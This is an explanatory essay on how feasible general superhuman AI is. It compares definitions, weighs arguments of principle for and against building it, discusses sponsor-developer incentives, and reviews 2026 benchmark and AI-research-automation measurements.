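# How feasible general superhuman AI is, and how that affects who tries to build it

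## The question and its terms

General superhuman AI is a hypothetical AI system, or set of systems, that matches people at virtually all intellectual tasks and clearly surpasses them at some or most. The idea is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence, but large organisations now plan for something close to it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that within ten years human-level AI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

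The outcome of such plans depends on three linked questions. Can people build general superhuman AI, and at what cost? Which companies, states and investors try to build it, given what they believe about its feasibility and cost? Once some are trying, how do the terms funders set and the limits builders accept change the result?

Funding in turn affects feasibility. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated when the best supercomputers would match the raw processing power of a brain, then allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get machines that powerful. He added that the wait would be shorter if funding agencies came to appreciate what such AI could do, so his estimate depended partly on what funders believed.

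### General superhuman AI and AGI

The definition above follows AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, which calls a set of AI systems "superhuman" if together they reach human level on virtually all tasks and go well beyond it on some. Because no single person can do every job, AI Impacts compares the systems with the whole human population. To reach human level on a task, they must do it as well as the person who is best at it, at about the cost of that person's labour.

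On the AI Impacts definition, a large fleet of specialised systems would count as general superhuman AI, provided that between them they covered nearly everything. This weakens a well-known objection. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt that humans are truly general and think generality is a poor goal for machines. They would instead aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Their objection is about how to build such AI and what to call it, and the AI they want would plausibly meet the definition.

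Bostrom's term "superintelligence" sets a higher bar than the AI Impacts definition. In 1998 he defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most brilliant people in nearly every field, and he counted creativity in science, wisdom and social ability among those fields. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he wrote of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 paper leaves open what the intellect consists of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Any system that meets Bostrom's definition also meets the AI Impacts one, but a system that beats everyone at mathematics and programming and only equals a good human manager at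 running a department would meet the AI Impacts definition and not Bostrom's. "General superhuman AI" covers systems that meet either definition.

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their "ASI", artificial general superintelligence, has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The definition limits the experts' technology because with unlimited tools they could first build an ASI and then let it do the task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not meet any of these definitions because it only plays Go.

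AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Here too the bar moves from source to source:

- In the glossary of a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require performance equal to or above the human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks.
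- Genewein and colleagues ask only for the level of the median human on most of them.
- Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the policy research organisation RAND, look to the economy: AGI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.
- The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen puts the weight on learning. For Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, an AGI is a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent person, or better.

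The distance between AGI and general superhuman AI may be short. Today's systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. On the AI Impacts definition, the main remaining difference would then be whether the machine matches the median person or the best person at its weaker tasks. The step from one to the other could be small or large. Either way, a forecast for AGI can't be used as a date for superhuman AI without an argument for how one leads to the other.

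The term a company uses for its goal is poor evidence of what it is building. Microsoft uses "humanist superintelligence", which describes both a level of performance and a purpose (service to people). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now prefers "superintelligence" to "AGI" as the name of the goal. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the choice of term as a matter of product roadmaps more than of metaphysics, which seems right.

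Nielsen also warns that people often respond to claims about AGI by citing something current language models cannot do. He compares this to refuting a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles. The abilities of current systems are evidence about how near AGI is, but they do not determine what the term means.

### Four senses of "feasible"

People who argue over whether general superhuman AI is feasible are often asserting and denying different things. Four senses need separating:

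1. It is physically possible: no law of nature rules such a system out.
2. It is within reach of known methods: people could get there by extending techniques they already have, without a discovery that nobody knows how to make.
3. It is affordable: some actor could pay for the attempt.
4. It is achievable by a given date.

A neuroscientist who holds that the brain is purely a physical machine has to grant that matter can be arranged to think as well as a person, and she may see no reason why it could not think better. She can still consistently believe that present methods lack something nobody has identified, that finding it will take generations, and that anyone who promises the result by 2035 is wrong. Pointing out that brains exist only supports a claim she already accepts.

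Bostrom made the same distinction in 1998. He wrote that studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and that even where the demand exists, they do not show when. AI Impacts also treats physical possibility and the practical feasibility of building superhuman AI as separate steps in its case that such AI is likely, and it needs a further argument to get from the first to the second.

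Whether a computer is affordable depends on who is buying it and when. In 1997, as Bostrom noted, the US government had ordered a $94 million computer for work on its nuclear weapons. It can take years after a government laboratory gets such a machine before an AI researcher gets time on one like it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed job fell fourfold every year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Thousands of organisations might then be able to pay for an attempt that only a handful can pay for now, even without any new ideas about intelligence. But the calculation applies only to a fixed job, and if general superhuman AI needs far more computation than today's systems use, the cost may stay the same or grow.

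Different actors also care about different senses of "feasible". An investor whose fund has to pay out within ten years needs the project to be affordable and to succeed soon. A state that fears a rival's success may act on just a modest chance that known methods could produce general superhuman AI.

### Training, compute and the frontier

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The core of such a system is a model, a computer program whose outputs depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. In post-training, developers refine what the model can do and how it behaves, for instance by rewarding good answers.

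All of this takes computing power, or compute, a term that covers the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Developers often count the compute used to train a model in FLOP, the elementary arithmetic operations that the computers carried out. Money helps a developer mainly by letting it buy or rent more compute. Spending continues after training because a model uses compute every time it answers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers increasingly improve performance by letting models use more compute when answering.

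The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. This relative definition is close to the one in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but there is no single agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sets it beside definitions that classify models by risk and beside legal thresholds, where a government places duties on anyone who exceeds a set amount of training compute. Regulators can check a compute threshold, but it goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids fixed thresholds for a similar reason and treats the boundary as shifting with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a system. Under the relative definition, a developer that stops improving its systems drops off the frontier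 as others advance. The most capable system in the world may also still be far from general superhuman AI.

### Sponsors and developers

A developer is the organisation that builds the AI. A sponsor is whoever supplies the money, computing power or legal permission that the developer needs. Sponsors include investors, donors and states that can grant or refuse a licence. A developer and its sponsor can be part of the same firm, as when Alphabet, Google's parent company, pays for Google DeepMind's work.

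A sponsor and the people it employs can have different interests even when both want the project to succeed. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it and has to get the agent to do what the principal wants. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* gives the economists' term for what the principal loses when this fails, "agency rents". According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom's 2014 book describes two such problems, the first between a sponsor and the people it employs and the second between the developer and its own AI.

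Developers and their sponsors can disagree partly because they know different things. The developer's staff know how the work is going, and the sponsor mostly knows what they tell it. The two also stand to gain and lose different things. An investor may need a product to sell this year while the laboratory wants six more months of testing, or a cautious government may ask for delay while researchers badly want to be first. Better forecasts would not remove these conflicts. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can still reach different conclusions, because they value outcomes differently or tolerate different risks. They also note that the head of a frontier laboratory and a research funder may face different constraints on how fast they can act.

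Sponsors and developers can both restrict the work. A sponsor's condition is a term attached to support, such as a milestone, a right to the resulting technology or a ban on some use. A developer's limit is a restriction it places on itself, such as a rule to pause when safeguards are lacking. A developer can drop its own limit at any time, unless it has bound itself in some way, but it has to persuade the sponsor or find another sponsor to escape a condition.

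### What the evidence can establish

Arguments from general principles can be evidence about whether general superhuman AI is physically possible. They are weaker evidence about whether known methods could be enough to build it, and they give no estimate of what it would cost or when it would arrive.

Measurements of cost, compute and performance on benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems) show where the frontier is and how fast it has moved. Projecting that trend into the future assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and test questions leak into training data, which inflates the scores.

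Surveys and prediction markets record what people believe. That is close to ideal evidence about who will try to build general superhuman AI, since people commit money based on their beliefs whether or not they are true, but it is much weaker evidence about the technology itself. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's record against, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely. Differences in definition explain only some of this disagreement.

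Formal models, of the kind economists build, derive consequences from stated assumptions. For example, a model might assume a prize, a cost and a chance of success, and use them to predict which firms enter and how much care they take. Such a model can reveal a consequence that nobody had noticed, but it isn't evidence that real companies resemble the firms in it.

In a laboratory experiment, volunteers face such a choice for small sums of real money. The experimenter can change one thing, such as the odds of winning, and see how behaviour changes. It is a matter of judgment how far the result applies to a board of directors with billions at stake.

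Case histories involve the real stakes, but each case happened only once, with many causes acting together, and nobody can rerun it with a different funder or a lower estimate of the odds of success. The record is also skewed toward projects that people started, because a project that someone judged hopeless and never began may leave no documents.

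## Arguments that general superhuman AI can or cannot be built

Arguments of principle for general superhuman AI usually begin with the fact that human brains exist and try to get from there to machines. AI Impacts sets out one such argument in ten steps:

1. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.
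3. Machines have some built-in advantages over brains.
4. So superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible.
5. If it is physically possible, people can probably make it.
6. Existing AI already does many of the things that human minds do, at some level of performance, so reaching human level probably does not take utterly different methods.
7. So people can very likely build superhuman AI.
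8. Superhuman AI would be extremely valuable, because it could do most human work better or more cheaply.
9. So there will probably be large incentives to build it.
10. So someone probably will.

The first four steps are about physical possibility, the next three about whether people can build such a system, and the last three about whether anyone will.

### Brains and hardware

Step 1 is not obviously true. If each brain only has room for the knowledge of one career, a machine that could do any career would have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost more to run. AI Impacts avoids this problem by comparing machines with the whole human population.

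In defending step 2, AI Impacts concedes that people are already at the limit on a few tasks. A careful adult plays noughts and crosses as well as anyone ever will, and there is little to gain from superhuman skill at choosing lunch from a menu. But people turned out to be far from the limit at Go, and a machine could do even the easy tasks faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is.

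The figures behind step 3 come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarised by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Signals in the brain travel at some hundreds of metres a second, while light in an optical link travels at 300 million, about a million times as fast. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a brain, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Software does not get tired, and it is much easier to edit and copy than a brain.

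The difference in speed between processors and neurons is weaker evidence for general ability than it may seem. One processor cycle is not equivalent to one thought, and the brain compensates for slow neurons by running tens of billions of them at once. More speed also only lets a program finish the same work sooner. A pocket calculator already does arithmetic faster than any person, but making it a million times faster would not enable it to draft a contract.

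The hardware figures matter more for what happens after AGI is built than for whether it can be built. Once a developer had a program that could do what a competent researcher does, it could run the program much faster or run thousands of copies, and the result would probably surpass any individual at many tasks.

### Things that are possible but that nobody can make

The argument is most likely to fail at step 5. AI Impacts itself points out that something physically possible may still be impossible to make on purpose. For example, the water at Niagara Falls has moved in one exact pattern over the last ten minutes, so that pattern is physically possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it.

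AI Impacts gives a second example, the hash function, which quickly turns any input into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, though, nobody can work backwards from a string to an input that produces it, even when they know such an input exists.

People create brains by having children, without knowing how brains work, but that does not show that they can deliberately make something else with the same abilities.

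AI Impacts argues that when people can't build something that is physically possible, it is usually for one of two reasons. They may be unable to turn a description of what they want into instructions for making it. Or they may have the instructions but be unable to follow them precisely enough, for example because tiny errors grow until the result is nothing like the plan. AI Impacts thinks neither reason applies to superhuman AI, so it considers the physical possibility of such AI strong evidence that people can build it.

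The answer works well for the second reason, because nobody needs to reproduce a particular brain molecule by molecule. Only one pattern of water matches Niagara Falls as it was ten minutes ago, but any system that does the work of a brain would be enough, and there may be a vast number of those.

The answer is less convincing for the first reason. "A system that does every task as well as the best human" describes what the machine should do, but not how to make one. Similarly, someone looking for the input that produces a given string of characters knows what the input must do, but not how to find it. The dispute is about whether people can find such a program in a reasonable time.

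Step 6 helps here, because people have already found programs that recognise images and write fluent language. In 2022, AI Impacts claimed only that such programs weakly support the argument. The systems of 2026 support it more strongly.

### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning ahead. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that engineers, who can plan ahead, should therefore be able to produce it too, and within this century. Moravec noted that birds, bats and insects likewise showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it.

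Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this argument as it applies to AGI or better, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains. They focus on the difficulty that people could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

In a thought experiment, two universes each have a trillion planets with life. Intelligence evolves on half of those planets in the first universe, but on only one in the second, through extreme luck. Biologists in both universes study their origins and find that evolution produced them. If those in the second universe conclude that intelligence evolves as easily as it does in the first, they overestimate how often it evolves by a factor of 500 billion, and they can't detect the mistake from their own existence.

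Now suppose that a biologist does not know which of these universes she lives in and starts out thinking them equally likely. Philosophers disagree about whether her own existence should change her mind:

- On the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers of her kind in her universe. Every such observer, in either universe, comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. So she has learned nothing and should stay at even odds.
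- On the *self-indication assumption*, she should also favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in her position it implies. The first universe has 500 billion civilisations and the second has one, so if civilisations are about the same size she should think the first 500 billion times as likely.

The self-indication assumption saves the evolutionary argument, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it can override almost any finding in biology. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Suppose the biological evidence made that case a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one. Someone who accepts the assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the easy case is true.

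Someone who rejects it needs evidence that luck in human ancestry can't explain. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also use tools, and their lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. So once animals have a simple nervous system, these abilities can probably evolve without extraordinary luck.

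Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this evidence has gaps. An octopus's brain may work in a way that does not extend to human-level thought, just as the methods in chess programs do not carry over easily to other tasks. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution could have been the lucky step. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by reaching it first.

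The timing of evolution also provides some evidence that intelligence is rare. Intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which will be habitable for about five and a half billion years in total. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually appeared quickly, people should expect to find themselves much earlier in their planet's life. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched a planet's habitable period. That leaves the possibility that intelligence usually takes far longer to appear than planets stay habitable, in which case Earth was very lucky.

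But the same kind of reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. If several very unlikely steps must happen in order before a deadline, then in the rare cases where they all do, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth has about a billion years left, so the gaps are long and there is room for only a few steps. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven steps, only 21% of the Earth-like planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. At most one such step probably happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

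Even if intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, engineers might be unable to build it. They could try to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual pace would not be enough. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems. That might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and Shulman and Bostrom saw no way to tell which.

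Engineers may well find a cleverer method than evolution's, but the fact that evolution produced intelligence is no evidence that they will. The argument from evolution is therefore evidence against intelligence being a fluke that nobody could repeat, but it gives almost no indication of the resources needed to repeat it.

### The intractability proof

The most ambitious argument against the feasibility of AGI is a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a program with human abilities exists in principle, but they argue that nobody could find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

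They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them, and the data contain no errors. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would. For a situation *s* drawn at random, the program must satisfy

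Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of a situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Ingenia only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

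The proof relies on a different problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases are impractical to solve. In Hirahara's problem, someone receives a set of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer. They are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They have to say which is true.

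Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. Someone could run it on Hirahara's examples several times and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat the coin, the first case would be true. Otherwise, the second would be. This would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

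*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a serious flaw in the proof. Ingenia only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, while the examples in Hirahara's problem can follow any pattern. A method that learned human behaviour quickly might be useless on Hirahara's examples, so it would not produce a contradiction. The proof only works if Ingenia's method must handle every possible source of examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions cannot be learned in practice, but human behaviour is far from arbitrary; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

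Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out something programs learned to do more than a decade ago. The mathematics would be the same if "AGI" were replaced throughout with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs.

The proof would be hard to repair because that would require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some kinds of pattern and bad at others. Some networks learn images easily because their design suits images, and another design might suit human behaviour.

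One possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, some of which nobody could learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper, and that a learner that could see the written steps might find these algorithms much easier to learn. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases for AGI.

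Even a repaired proof would not quite be about general superhuman AI, because Ingenia succeeds by doing what people do, and a system that surpasses people must often do something else. For example, a program that beats every professional at Go has to choose some moves that they would not.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AGI is possible but deny that learning from data can produce it with a realistic amount of computation. But their proof shows only that learning takes an infeasible amount of computation for a method that must work whatever the data are like. They are right, though, that being possible in principle doesn't make AGI inevitable.

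### Complex systems and tacit knowledge

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI, and anything more capable, is impossible. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine. As Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they believe the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour accurately. They argue that no mathematical model can do this for a complex system like the brain, whose behaviour depends, among other things, on more than its last one or two states.

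Rapaport, a computer scientist, doubts that building an AGI requires emulating a brain. He argues that it only has to get within the range of human ability, by whatever means. It does not need a perfect model of the world, since people get by without one. A self-driving car, for example, only has to be about as safe as a human driver, and human drivers have accidents.

Rapaport also distinguishes between what is mathematically impossible and what cannot be done with known mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean that AGI is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem, which would take a program that can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, but they offer no comparable proof about AGI. They mostly show that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems exactly, and they appeal to the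 authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics. Rapaport answers that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either.

They also made the more specific claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to a conversation as a whole. That claim now looks weak. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably responds this way already, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

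Landgrebe and Smith's most interesting point is that errors in an approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. This is the problem with remaking Niagara Falls, and it would be decisive if an AI had to predict one person's brain from moment to moment. It is much less of a problem for an AI that only has to act sensibly in an unpredictable world, as people do. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible, but their evidence is that present methods cannot copy a brain exactly, which does not rule out an AGI that isn't a copy of a brain.

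In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland also argues that AGI is impossible, because computers are not in the world. He revives an argument by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, that much human knowledge is tacit. People cannot fully put it into words, and they acquire it by having bodies, growing up and taking part in a culture.

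This objection is stronger against some methods than against AGI itself. If Fjelland is right about where tacit knowledge comes from, a system that learns only from recorded data may never have it, but a machine that spent years acting among people might. It is also unclear how many intellectual tasks require tacit knowledge, or whether a system could do them well without it.

### Will someone build whatever is feasible and valuable?

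Suppose that people can build general superhuman AI. AI Impacts still has to show that they will, and it regards step 9, about incentives, as relatively uncertain. It argues that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, unless the best feasible system turns out to be only slightly better than people. For that value to get a system built, several other things have to be true:

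- **The builder keeps enough of the value.** AI Impacts expects this by analogy with other commercial software. But if several developers had similar systems, they might undercut one another until customers got most of the benefit. A government could also tax the profits heavily or take over the system.
- **The likely reward is larger than the cost.** A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion is worth $1 billion on average, so a developer that cares only about average returns would refuse to pay $10 billion for it. The ten steps contain no estimate of the cost or of the odds.
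- **Someone who wants to build it can get the money, the computing power and the permission.**
- **The law and public opinion leave the reward intact.** AI Impacts grants that social or legal consequences could cancel it.
- **The potential builders do not all agree to hold back,** or they agree and somebody breaks the agreement.

Cheaper computing would make the second and third conditions easier to meet. It would also make the last one easier to meet, because more actors would have to keep to any agreement. A state that wanted a military advantage might pay for a project even if no investor expected to profit from it.

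AI Impacts concludes only that someone will probably build superhuman AI *at some point*. That could still be true if a worldwide ban lasted thirty years and then collapsed. It would be wrong only if laws or agreements held everywhere someone could build the system, for as long as anyone could. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust over centuries, but it is almost no help in predicting what will happen by 2035.

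The last three steps also leave out what people believe. Incentives depend on what people think they can build, so funders can put billions into a project that is bound to fail and give nothing to one that would have succeeded.

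## Measured progress and the cost of an attempt

Measurements partly show how far known methods are from general superhuman AI and how much it would cost to get there, which arguments of principle leave open. By late 2026 the best AI systems did very well at tasks that a computer can mark, including some that take a skilled person days, but noticeably worse at work that needs judgment. Staying at the frontier cost more every year, though matching the performance of earlier frontier systems kept getting cheaper.

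### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. It gives a model a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

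METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time. With β = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. This does not mean that every task is a coin toss. When METR first put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

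*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026) lists some of the later values in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that took a programmer four minutes. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025 on a revised set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, reached 12 hours in February 2026.

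The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs many tasks that a model fails to find where its success rate falls to one half, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves many of those, a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the estimate by days. In May METR warned on its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

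METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, the update puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. The longer tasks let METR measure the most capable models again for now, but at that pace horizons would grow from one week to about ten in a year, and METR would need new tasks again.

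We could infer little about most jobs even from an exact horizon. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks in the January suite are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

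### Index scores and saturated tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth had sped up by 90% from April 2024.

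The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150, and no score marks the level of the best human or of general superhuman AI. A 14-point gain means that models did better on hard benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how far they are from either level.

Two difficult tests went from almost no success to near-perfect scores within months. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small game-like worlds without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half a percent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

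- 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This is the score to compare with those of other models.
- 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the second score and claims that the model "saturates" the test. Both scores are from the same day, so the difference between them shows how much a model's results can depend on the software around it, not progress over time. The higher score is a fair one to use when judging feasibility, since general superhuman AI could be a model plus its software, but it can't go on the same trend line as the lower scores.

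FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

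Once a test is saturated, it can no longer distinguish a system that barely passes from one that could do far harder work. It also covers only what its designers could mark. Systems tested on Tier 4 were given problems already known to have definite answers, but a mathematician also has to decide which problems are worth years of work. General superhuman AI would have to choose such problems as well as solve them.

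Results on less tidy work suggest that this gap is real. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports similar findings from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many human proposals would presumably not be useful either, but the results still matter because these are the newest models and the tasks are close to AI research.

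One likely reason for the gap is the way developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. The most important question these tests leave open about known methods is probably whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

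### AI that speeds up AI research

The amount of work left before general superhuman AI matters less if AI systems can help do it. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from AI developers, who have the data and a stake in how it is perceived.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

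OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern". The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities, so it is a long way from running a research programme itself.

The company gave more detail in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). These figures are also its own estimates:

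| Research tasks that would take a person | Agents' success rate in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take around three hours, while the best models in METR's tests do so on tasks that take about a week. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, because a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer. But that seems unlikely to explain a more than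 tenfold difference.

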